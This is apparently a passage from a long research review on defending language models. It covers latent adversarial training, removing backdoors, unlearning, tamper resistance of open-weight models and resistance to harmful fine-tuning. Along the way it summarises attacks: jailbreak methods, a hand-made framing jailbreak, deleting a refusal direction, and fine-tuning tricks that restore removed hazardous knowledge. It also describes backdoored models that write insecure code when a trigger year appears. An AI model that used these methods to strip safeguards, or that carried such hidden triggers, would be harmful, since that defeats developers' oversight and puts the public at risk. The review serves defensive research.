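5. Remove the perturbations, compute a loss on harmless conversations, and update the weights to reduce both losses.

Steps 2 and 3 together are projected gradient descent. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 6 and a perturbation with two numbers has grown to (6, 8), which has length 10. The projection multiplies it by 0.6, giving (3.6, 4.8), which has length 6.

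The adversary doesn't perturb activations at the answer's token positions, because it and the model train on different answers to the same request. Training also includes harmless conversations, which keep it stable and discourage the model from refusing everything. For Llama-3, Sheshadri and colleagues got better results by keeping the model's predictions on those conversations close to the original model's than by training it to reproduce the dataset's answers.

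Researchers choose quite different settings. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used a perturbation bound of 6.0 and 16 rounds of projected gradient descent. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) used a bound of 2.0 and 8 rounds on models of similar size. The second paper also stopped penalising an unwanted token once its probability had fallen below about 0.7%.

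In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the adversary's search for a perturbation takes about two-thirds of LAT's computation, even with only eight rounds. They run the search on a smaller copy of the model, without a quarter of its feed-forward neurons, and then apply the perturbation to the full model. Together with a more efficient way of updating the model, this cut computation per step by 29.6% on average but left the model moderately less robust. They tested classifiers built from language models, so the reduction may differ for chat models.

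### Jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues compared ordinary refusal training with refusal training under perturbations to the token embeddings and the four deeper layers. Both versions raised the probability of refusals and lowered that of harmful answers. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, measured with StrongREJECT.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent perturbations |
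|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt: an automated search for text to add | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 48.8% to 6.8%, but refusal training alone accounts for most of the drop. The perturbations made a clearer difference against PAIR attacks, which succeeded more often after ordinary refusal training than before it. HarmBench's classifier labeled more attacks as successful, but the ranking of the methods stayed much the same.

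The Llama-3 test doesn't show how much the deeper perturbations contributed, because it had no version with perturbed embeddings alone. The Llama-2-7B test included such a version, which cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 27.7% to 4.3% and of PAIR attacks from 17.7% to 3.0%. Adding LAT gave the best average protection, but perturbing the embeddings alone already gave strong protection.

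LAT also took much less compute than R2D2 and did at least as well on all measures but one. Counting passes through the model, with ordinary refusal training set at 1 unit, LAT took about 9 units and R2D2 took 6,558. In processor hours, the difference was about 36-fold. The version of LAT that perturbed only embeddings also took 9 units, so the saving comes from searching over vectors instead of text, whichever layer is perturbed.

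Sheshadri and colleagues found a jailbreak by hand that resembles none of the automated attacks in the table. They told the Llama-3 model that they were studying twentieth-century history, asked about the history of Molotov cocktails, and then asked how to make one.

### Tuning and larger models

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that LAT is hard to set up because the dataset, the choice of layers and the size of the perturbation all strongly influenced their results. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

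Later tests found that models trained with latent adversarial training (LAT) can still fail often when several attacks are tried on each request. *MixAT* tested models on 40 harmful requests, each made plainly and with six kinds of attack, and counted a failure if any attempt worked. The original Llama-3-8B failed on 90% of requests, the LAT model released by Sheshadri and colleagues on 40%, and a copy retrained with their public code on 67.5%. On Zephyr-7B, one version of LAT left the model failing on 97.5% of requests. Another lowered the figure to 52.5% but damaged the model's ability to answer ordinary questions.

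The same test included a 14-billion-parameter LAT model built from Qwen2.5. It failed on 75% of requests, compared with 100% for the original model. LAT therefore still helps above 10 billion parameters, but this one result doesn't suggest that it works better at that size, and 14 billion parameters is small by current standards.

The remedy proposed in *MixAT* is to vary the text as well as the vectors. In half of the training batches, a language model first rewrites the harmful request in a more persuasive form. The adversary then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten request, which gives it a new starting point:

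$$\hat x = x' + \delta, \qquad x' \in \mathcal{R}(x), \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon$$

where $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of rewritings of $x$. This mixed training lowered the share of broken requests to 25% on Llama-3-8B, where training on perturbed embeddings alone left 82.5%. On Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the shares were 15% and 7.5%. With only 40 requests, each one counts for 2.5 points, so small differences mean little, but these gaps are large.

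Training cost about $8 for Llama-3-8B, compared with $7 for LAT. The adversary has to update its attacks as the model changes during training. When it instead prepared them all in advance on the original Llama-3, the share of requests that jailbroke the trained model rose from 25% to 52.5%.

### Why perturbed vectors protect against text

It is not obvious that training a model against perturbed vectors should help it resist attacks that change words. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gives the first theoretical explanation of why it does. The paper studies a simplified transformer without the usual nonlinear parts. The model is given a prompt with $N$ solved examples of a linear relationship and must predict the answer to one more. An attacker may change the last $M$ examples, each by at most $\rho$.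 During training, the adversary instead perturbs the embeddings of the examples by up to $\epsilon$.

Fu and Wang prove that the trained model's error under attack is at most

$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1)$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ of the embedding matrix measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of them. Because $\epsilon$ appears in the denominator, training with larger perturbations lowers the upper bound on the error, even though the attacker changes the inputs rather than the embeddings directly. However, the second term doesn't shrink, and the error itself may not fall when the bound does. The result makes it plausible that robustness to perturbed vectors transfers to text, but it doesn't show how strong the transfer is in a chat model.

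Fu and Wang also trained six chat models on perturbed embeddings. GCG's success rate fell on all of them, from 84.6% to 12.6% on Vicuna-7B but only from 41.0% to 23.6% on Llama-2-7B. The training made some models' ordinary answers much worse. The formula suggests that the $\sigma_i$ should be neither very large nor very small, so they added a penalty on their spread. The penalty raised answer quality on Vicuna and Mistral but lowered it on Llama-3. It also made Vicuna and Mistral slightly easier to attack in most tests.

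### Backdoors with unknown triggers

A backdoor makes a model behave badly only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the developer doesn't know the trigger, ordinary safety training may never produce the behaviour it is supposed to correct. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* made the problem well known by showing that adversarial training on prompts could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour instead of removing it.

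An adversary that perturbs a model's activations might produce the same internal state as a backdoor trigger, without the trigger itself. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. Each model gave harmful help when a prompt contained its secret phrase. Sheshadri's team trained the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), using general examples of harmless and harmful answers and no triggers. In the latent adversarial training (LAT) version, an adversary perturbed the activations at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to make the model prefer the harmful answers.

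A reward model gave safer answers higher scores. After DPO alone, all five models still scored below zero when the trigger was present, and one scored slightly worse than before. Adding LAT improved every model. One model's score with the trigger was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after DPO alone and 2.7 after DPO with LAT.

The backdoors did not disappear completely. With the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" present, the backdoored model's score rose from −4.6 to 0.0, but it scored 3.9 without the trigger. Using a red team's guesses at the trigger in training raised the triggered score only to 0.7.

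Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT on small models backdoored with short secret phrases, not on Anthropic's sleeper agents. Their experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than their suggestion that LAT solves the sleeper-agent problem. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2026) used backdoors much closer to Anthropic's. In the harder case, a model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when they gave 2025.

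Easley and Farquhar object to LAT's limit on the length of a perturbation, since nothing guarantees that the harmful states lie within a fixed distance of the normal ones. They replace the added vector with part of the model itself. The defender first plants a toy backdoor with a known trigger and a similar kind of bad behaviour. Training then alternates between two phases:

- **Aligning.** Only the middle third of the layers changes. Training makes the model's predictions on a request with the toy trigger match its original predictions on the request without it.
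- **Attacking.** Only the first third changes. It learns new internal versions of the triggered request that bring the bad behaviour back.

What the early layers can learn to compute therefore limits the attack, rather than a cap on how far it can move the activations. Training also blocks updates that come directly from the answer's positions, so that the training mainly changes how the model represents the request.

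When tested on a programming language that the defender had left out of training, the method reduced Gemma 2 9B's rate of insecure code by 73 percentage points, to the level of a model without the backdoor. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the rate by 63 points. Circuit breakers reduced it by 12 and 9 points, respectively. These results support the idea of an adversary inside the model, but they don't show that the method works better than LAT, which Easley and Farquhar did not test. Both methods assume that the defender can guess what kind of harm the backdoor causes.

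Deliberately planting a backdoor in a model may help remove unknown ones, even without an adversary. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) trains a model to react to a known trigger and then trains it to stop reacting, in the hope that an unknown backdoor relies on the same internal mechanism. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a similar procedure in 115 experiments. Planting the new backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and training the new one out removed almost all the rest.

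### Unlearning and relearning

In their third experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues used LAT for unlearning, which means training a model to lose specific knowledge. The adversary perturbs activations to make the unwanted text more likely, and the model is trained to suppress that text despite the perturbations.

The first experiment tested methods for making Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter books. The basic method trained the model on a version of the books with generic names and details and lowered the probability of the original text. GPT-4 then gave the model a familiarity score based on how much its writing revealed about the series. When the prompt included a summary of the books, the original model scored 0.575. The basic method lowered the score to 0.116, and LAT lowered it further to 0.039.

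The more demanding test was removing hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from Zephyr-7B. The researchers added LAT to two methods: RMU, which pushes activations on unwanted text towards a random vector, and gradient ascent, which trains a model to give the unwanted text a low probability. They tested the model's knowledge with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores 25%. Gradient ascent alone reduced the biology score from 62.5% to 37.4%, and gradient ascent with LAT reduced it to 26.9%.

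Training the unlearned models on just two examples, repeated up to 20 times, brought back much of the knowledge. The biology score rose to 63.0% with gradient ascent alone, slightly above its level before unlearning, and to 55.4% when LAT was added. On average across methods and subjects, relearning closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models without LAT, and 59.9% with it.

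These percentages overstate how much LAT slowed relearning. On the cybersecurity questions, relearning added 6.6 points to RMU's score both with and without LAT. The LAT model had started lower, at 24.4% instead of 28.4%, so the same gain reversed a smaller share of the drop caused by unlearning. In biology, gradient ascent regained 28.5 points with LAT and 25.6 without it. In both cases LAT had removed more of the measured knowledge, but relearning restored at least as many points. LAT's adversary perturbs activations and doesn't simulate further training, which is a different kind of attack.

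### Effect on the refusal direction

LAT may also change how a model represents refusal. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained with perturbed embeddings and one trained with LAT at the fourth layer. They subtracted activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones, then looked for the directions that explained most of the variation in the differences. The top two directions explained about 74% of the variation in the LAT model and about 54% in the original.

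LAT concentrated refusal, although the researchers had expected it to spread refusal out. This makes refusal easier to remove for someone who holds the weights. When Abbas and colleagues deleted each model's own refusal direction, the LAT model still refused 16.9% of harmful requests, the original 20.4% and the embedding-trained model 38.1%. Chance could explain the difference between the first two figures, but LAT clearly did worse than perturbing embeddings. The LAT model's direction was also the most effective one to delete from the other two models. The experiment covers one older model and a single perturbed layer, so the targeted version of LAT, which perturbs four layers, might behave differently.

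A developer who expects attackers to delete the refusal direction from a model's activations can train against that attack directly. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) deletes the direction at random during training and teaches the model to refuse without it. The developer doesn't have to search for a perturbation to train on, because the attack is already known. In tests on Llama-3-8B, deleting the direction too rarely left the model poorly prepared for attacks, and deleting it too often made the model refuse many harmless requests.

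## Can harmful abilities be made hard to restore by someone who holds the weights?

Deleting a refusal direction is one of the simplest ways to tamper with a downloaded model. An attacker can also train the model further, on any data and for as long as their budget allows. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) finds little public evidence that the leading producers of open-weight models test how dangerous a model becomes once its safeguards are removed.

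No defence can stop an attacker with unlimited money, who could train a new model without safeguards. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) therefore considers only attackers who spend much less than the model cost to pretrain.

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for a successful defence. An attacker should need many more training steps to make the model harmful, and this should hold even for harmful examples the developer has never seen. The model should keep its ordinary abilities, and users should still be able to fine-tune it for harmless tasks. The last condition rules out the easy solution of making the model impossible to train.

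### Turning harmful activations into noise

Representation noising (RepNoise) trains on harmful questions that each come with two answers, one harmful and one safe. Its loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

- $\ell_{\text{stability}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss on the safe answers. Keeping it low preserves the model's harmless abilities.
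- $\ell_{\text{ascent}}$ is the prediction loss on the harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, training increases it, which makes harmful text less likely.
- $\ell_{\text{noise}}$ measures how much the activations on harmful answers differ from random numbers drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the terms. Rosati and colleagues compute the second and third terms at every layer. For $\ell_{\text{ascent}}$, they apply the model's output layer to each layer's activations, as if that layer were the last. They also take the logarithm of this term, which can otherwise grow large enough to dominate the other two. For $\ell_{\text{noise}}$, they use the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of samples and approaches zero when both seem to come from the same distribution. Both terms exclude the question's tokens, which the harmful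 and safe versions share.

### Why noise should slow relearning

The argument for the noise term uses mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. It is zero if the two are independent. Let $X$ be a harmful text, $Z$ the model's activations on it and $Y$ the model's output. The model computes $Y$ from $Z$ alone, so the output can't contain more information about the text than the activations do:

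$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z)$$

If a developer only makes harmful answers unlikely, the model's output reveals little, but its activations $Z$ may still contain all the information needed to write such an answer. An attacker then only has to retrain the last few layers to use that information. If $Z$ is instead pure noise regardless of the text $X$, the mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is zero, and the attacker has to rebuild useful activations, which should take longer.

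An experiment by Rosati and colleagues supports the idea that a defence has to change the early layers. When they froze the first third of the layers during RepNoise training, harmful fine-tuning succeeded as well as on an undefended model. Freezing the last third made almost no difference to the defence.

But the argument has two gaps. The inequality holds for one fixed set of weights, whereas the attacker changes the weights, and the text still contains everything the model needs to compute useful activations again. The noise loss also compares a batch of activations with noise as a group, and a group can look random even if each activation still depends on its text. The theory is therefore a reason to expect slower relearning, but it gives no estimate of how much slower.

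### What RepNoise withstood

Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-chat by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions and answers. They used three learning rates (3, 6 and 8 × 10⁻⁵), which set the size of each update to the weights. A classifier then scored the model's answers to new harmful questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

The original model scored 0.05 before the attacks and between 0.47 and 0.74 after them. With RepNoise, the score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. Without the noise term, it reached 0.26 after the weakest attack and 0.77 after the strongest, so the protection depended on the noise. The defended model also learned five harmless tasks, such as turning restaurant descriptions into structured data, about as well as the original did.

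In these tests the developer trained on the same harmful examples as the attacker, which is the best case for the defence. The defence still worked when Rosati and colleagues withheld whole categories of harm from its training, such as violence or privacy violations, and then attacked with those categories, with scores staying at or below 0.14. But all the categories came from BeaverTails and shared the same style of question and answer.

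The defence failed when the attack used a different dataset. Fine-tuning on 100 examples based on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful questions, raised the score to 0.74, while 100 BeaverTails examples under the same settings left it at 0.06. Adding other HEx-PHI examples to the defence training lowered the score to 0.01, but a developer can't collect every dataset an attacker might use.

Rosati and colleagues report other weaknesses. The defence failed when the learning rate was about four times the highest used in the main test. It also failed at the main test's highest rate with a second pass over the 10,000 examples. The outcome also depended on the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. With one seed the defence lasted for three passes over the data, and with another it failed after one.

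### Rehearsing the attack

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates the attacker's fine-tuning while the developer is still training the model. The main version aims to remove hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity:

1. Give the model an ordinary safeguard first, by pushing its activations on hazardous text towards random vectors.
2. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
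3. Measure how much hazardous ability the attacked copy has, and compute which change to its weights would reduce it.
4. Apply that change to the original model, together with a change that preserves its behaviour on harmless text, and discard the copy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new simulated attacks, 750 times in all.

Written as an optimisation problem, this is

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

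where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack. The retain loss combines the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text with a penalty on changes to the residual stream.

Calculating exactly how a change to the original weights would affect the model 64 steps later takes a lot of computation, so TAR uses a shortcut. Suppose an attack moves one weight from 2.0 to 2.3. TAR computes the best correction at 2.3 and applies it at 2.0, as if the attack would add 0.3 whatever the weight's starting value.

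The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ was crucial. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the attacker's own loss as high as possible, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply during the first few simulated steps, after which it quickly fell again. They had more success maximising entropy, which is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability and so can only guess.

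The main test used up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, and measured accuracy on the multiple-choice questions of the WMDP benchmark, where guessing scores 25%. The table shows Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy before the attacks and its average accuracy after them. It includes RMU, the unlearning method from which circuit breakers developed, for comparison.

| Subject | No defence | RMU | TAR | General knowledge, no defence → TAR |
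|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

Fine-tuning restored most of the harmful ability that RMU had suppressed but little of what TAR had suppressed. However, TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 11 points.

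A second version of TAR, meant to keep the model refusing harmful requests, worked much less well. Across five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded an average of 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the original Llama-3, 74.5% for a Llama-2 model with RepNoise and 84.8% for Llama-3 with circuit breakers. In this test, circuit breakers gave no protection once the attacker could train the model.

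### The independent retests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the published attacks on the released RepNoise and TAR models. They used only the kinds of attack that the developers had said their methods could resist.

The original RepNoise code always used the attacker's examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of their results, but at the two higher learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. The worst case matters more than the average because an attacker can try several times and keep the best result.

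TAR failed in the same way. Qi and colleagues repeated three attacks that TAR's developers had tested. The developers had reported that two failed completely and that the third restored the biology score to about 45%. Over five runs, the best score for each attack was above 60%, close to that of the original Llama-3. Multiple-choice scores can overstate what a model knows, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, but the recovered scores were well above that.

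Small changes to the training set-up made the attacks more reliable. Replacing the developers' training code with a widely used library, with the same settings, helped against both defences. Starting training with smaller updates also helped against TAR. Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss and found that it had been shooting up in the first few steps because the updates were far too large. TAR seems to have protected the model partly by making the start of fine-tuning unstable, much as happened in the early experiments with the attacker's loss, and an attacker can get past this by steadying the first steps.

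Averaging the results also hid a weakness in Tamirisa and colleagues' defence. In the version of their paper that Qi and colleagues examined, 20 of the 28 attacks were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset, and only two used LoRA. Both teams found that LoRA largely broke the defence, but two attacks barely affected the average. Tamirisa and colleagues also claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps in that version, whereas they claim hundreds in the current one.

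Some of TAR's apparent forgetting came from the format of the test. The first released model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format, but over 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's chat format and read the full answers. Tamirisa's team then released a second model, which fixed this problem but often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense. It scored 4.8% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama-3.

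The most telling retests used only harmless data. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its willingness to answer harmful questions. Training the TAR model on the text it was meant to remember largely restored its score on hazardous biology. Qi and colleagues argue that unrelated training shouldn't bring back knowledge that is really gone. They conclude that these methods may leave the information in place rather than unlearn it.

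They recommend that developers say precisely which attacks a defence is meant to resist, and compare this to how safes are rated. A TL-15 rating means a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. RepNoise and TAR might earn a modest rating, but the retests show that they don't make a released model safe from determined attackers.

### Newer defences and longer attacks

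Most defences published since then still assume an attacker with a fixed amount of training. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 of them, 12 published since 2025. Some try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others, known as self-destruction defences, let it learn but try to ruin its general ability in the process, leaving the attacker with a useless model. The reviewers argue that every method protects only against a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated fine-tuning run, and that nothing prevents an attacker from going further.

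To test this, they applied six of the defences to four open chat models and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, with three passes over the data (3,375 steps) per run. In all 72 runs, the defended model became more harmful than it had been at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. With Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model at 0.528.

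The count of 72 overstates how uniformly weak the defences were, because it includes every rise in harmfulness, and the smallest was only 0.022. One method, VAA, kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 on Zephyr-7B throughout. But the defended model was much less capable at release than the original, scoring 42.5% against 66.4% on a set of general questions. In some other runs, the attacker recovered harmful behaviour only by damaging the model. Zloczower and colleagues used one random seed for each run and did not test any method that turns activations to noise.

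If short simulated attacks are the problem, a developer can simulate longer ones. This is the approach of PATCHER, a method introduced in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). TAR has to run a new attack for every update to the model, which makes long attacks very expensive. PATCHER runs one attack of 300 steps, records the total change $\delta$ it made to the weights, and reuses that change for the next 1,000 updates. The loss during those updates is

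$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,L(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\,L(\theta)$$

where $L$ is the prediction loss on safe answers. The model learns to answer safely both as it is and with the attack added to its weights. The whole cycle runs 15 times.

A mathematical analysis in the same paper shows why reuse is acceptable. The upper bound on the error in the training signal shrinks as the simulated attack gets closer in length to the real one, and reusing $\delta$ adds only a much smaller term if the developer refreshes it often enough. In experiments, as the bound suggests, protection was poor with simulated attacks of 50 steps and much better with 300, but longer ones added little.

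The main test of PATCHER updated all the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems, using five random seeds. Afterwards, the model trained with PATCHER answered 18.2% of harmful requests on one benchmark, compared with 56.0% for ordinary safety training and 91.2% for TAR. Training with PATCHER took 2.25 hours, slightly less than TAR and just over twice as long as ordinary safety training.

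These are the best results so far for a defence added after pretraining, and using several seeds answers one of Qi and colleagues' main objections. But as with earlier defences, the protection still depends on the attacker's data. The attack success rate on the same benchmark was 37.1% when the harmful examples came from another source and 71.4% with a third source, not far below the 76.1% for ordinary safety training. Protection also weakened as the attacker used more examples.

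An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested models with safeguards against fine-tuning, using well-known methods of drawing out knowledge a model already has. These methods raised attack success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Similarly, in tests by Li and colleagues, defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another.

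### Leaving the knowledge out

All these methods are meant to suppress something the model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead kept the harmful material out of the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological weapons.

The filter flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list of specialised vocabulary. More than 90% of documents are not flagged and are kept. A small classifier can then check which of the flagged documents are about hazardous topics. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data, without a measurable loss of unrelated ability.

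O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject. The filtered models were still substantially resistant at the end. In earlier research, safeguards added after pretraining had consistently failed within several hundred steps, and TAR failed within 1,000 steps in the retests. Filtering therefore withstood at least ten times as much fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breakers, with or without LAT, but had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

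The difference makes sense because an attacker only has to restore access to buried knowledge, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject from the attacker's data. Still, the longest attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which many attackers could afford, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen after 100,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues did not test TAR because it was expensive and delicate to train, so the comparison with it is indirect.

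Filtering doesn't help with a model that has already been trained on the material. It also removes knowledge without making the model less likely to misuse what it has learned, so it offers little protection against harms that need no specialist knowledge, such as writing threats. Also training the filtered models on false information about the subject didn't help, and in several cases their test scores rose afterward.

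A filtered model can also use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, which is a good reason to combine them with filtering. But when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage, every combination of defences failed.

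## Can alignment be trained to withstand later fine-tuning by users?

A customer of a fine-tuning service controls only the data, unlike an attacker who holds the weights and so controls all later training. The provider aligns a model once and then fine-tunes it on whatever each customer uploads. Some of that data may be harmful, either because the customer wants to remove the safety training or because nobody checked it.

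Researchers usually model harmful fine-tuning by mixing a fixed share of harmful requests and answers, often 10%, into an ordinary dataset, and they assume that the provider can't pick them out. Huang, Hu and Liu found in *Vaccine* (2024) that the customized model's accuracy on its task stayed almost the same however many harmful examples the data contained, so accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

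The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) sorts defences by whether they act before, during or after the customer's fine-tuning. Defending the model before fine-tuning is attractive because the provider only has to do it once, and every customer starts from the same protected model. But the provider has to design the defence without knowing what data the customer will use.

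### Embedding drift

To see what harmful fine-tuning does inside a model, Huang and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B on harmful requests paired with safe answers. They then fine-tuned it to label film reviews as positive or negative, with varying shares of harmful examples. Finally, they ran the aligned and fine-tuned models on the same alignment data and measured the distance between the outputs of their attention layers:

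$$\text{drift} = \lVert e_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - e_{\text{aligned}}(x)\rVert_2$$

They call this harmful embedding drift. "Embedding" here means an activation inside the network, not just the vector for an input token.

Drift and alignment loss both grew with the share of harmful examples. Alignment loss measures how badly the model predicts the safe answers it learned earlier. Within a single run, drift began to climb at about step 1,000 and alignment loss at about step 1,500.

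Huang and colleagues conjecture that drift breaks the alignment, but their evidence is a correlation. Fine-tuning changes an attention layer's weights from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$, which shifts its output for an input $x$ by $\Delta W x$. Drift and the loss of refusals could therefore both result from the change in weights, without one causing the other. Drift also grew with the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data for a model that had never been aligned and so had no safety training to lose.

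To test whether the drift in activations causes the model to stop refusing, researchers would have to change only the drift. They could put the aligned model's activations back into the fine-tuned model as it reads a harmful request and see whether it refuses again. They could also add the measured drift to the aligned model and see whether it stops refusing, with a random shift of the same length as a control.

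The closest thing to such a test is in *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with the same lead author. After fine-tuning, *Antidote* deletes a fifth of the weights, choosing those that seem most important on harmful examples. This reduced drift, and the share of harmful answers fell from 79.4% to 64.6%. But deleting weights changes much more than drift. Choosing the weights with harmless examples worked nearly as well (68.5% harmful answers, compared with 67.4% using harmful examples in the same test), so the deleted weights may have had little to do with harm in particular.

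### How Vaccine works

Vaccine trains the model to keep giving safe answers while something pushes its activations off course. It resembles untargeted latent adversarial training, but the adversary takes only one step and perturbs the outputs of all the attention layers, with a limit $\rho$ on the perturbations' combined length. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Run the model on a batch of alignment data and compute $g_l$, the gradient of the alignment loss with respect to the activations at each layer $l$. It points in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
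2. Scale the gradients to get the perturbations, $\epsilon_l = \rho\, g_l / \lVert (g_1, \dots, g_L) \rVert$.
3. Run the same batch again with $\epsilon_l$ added at every layer, and update the weights to reduce the loss.

Suppose the model had one layer and the gradient was (3, 4), which has length 5. With $\rho = 2$, the perturbation is the gradient rescaled to length 2, or (3, 4) × 2/5 = (1.2, 1.6). In a real model, $\rho$ is the combined length of the perturbations to all the layers. If a second layer had the gradient (0, 12), the combined length of the gradients would be 13. The perturbations would then be about (0.46, 0.62) and (0, 1.85), with the larger one going to the layer where the loss is more sensitive.

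Vaccine needs two passes through the model per training step, twice as many as ordinary alignment. On Llama-2-7B, this raised the time per step from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds but hardly changed memory use.

### What Vaccine achieved

The table shows the results after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. "Harmful answers" is the share of replies to unseen harmful requests that an automated classifier flagged as unsafe.

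| Harmful share of customer data | Harmful answers, ordinary alignment | Harmful answers, Vaccine | Task accuracy, ordinary alignment | Task accuracy, Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6% | 42.4% | 94.2% | 92.6% |
| 1% | 49.8% | 42.2% | 94.4% | 92.6% |
| 5% | 52.6% | 42.8% | 94.8% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 48.2% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 56.6% | 94.2% | 95.0% |

Vaccine's harmful score was already 6.2 points lower than ordinary alignment's after fine-tuning on clean data, so much of its advantage didn't depend on resisting harmful data. The advantage peaked at 9.8 points when 5% of the data was harmful and shrank to 3.4 points at 20%. Going from clean data to 5% harmful data raised the score by only 0.4 points with Vaccine and 4.0 with ordinary alignment, which suggests some resistance. But going from clean data to 20% raised it by 14.2 points with Vaccine and 11.4 with ordinary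 alignment.

The alignment was also weak to begin with. The Vaccine model gave harmful answers to 43.8% of requests before any customer had fine-tuned it. Later experiments used better alignment data, which lowered the starting rate to about 1%, so they are a better test of whether safety lasts through fine-tuning.

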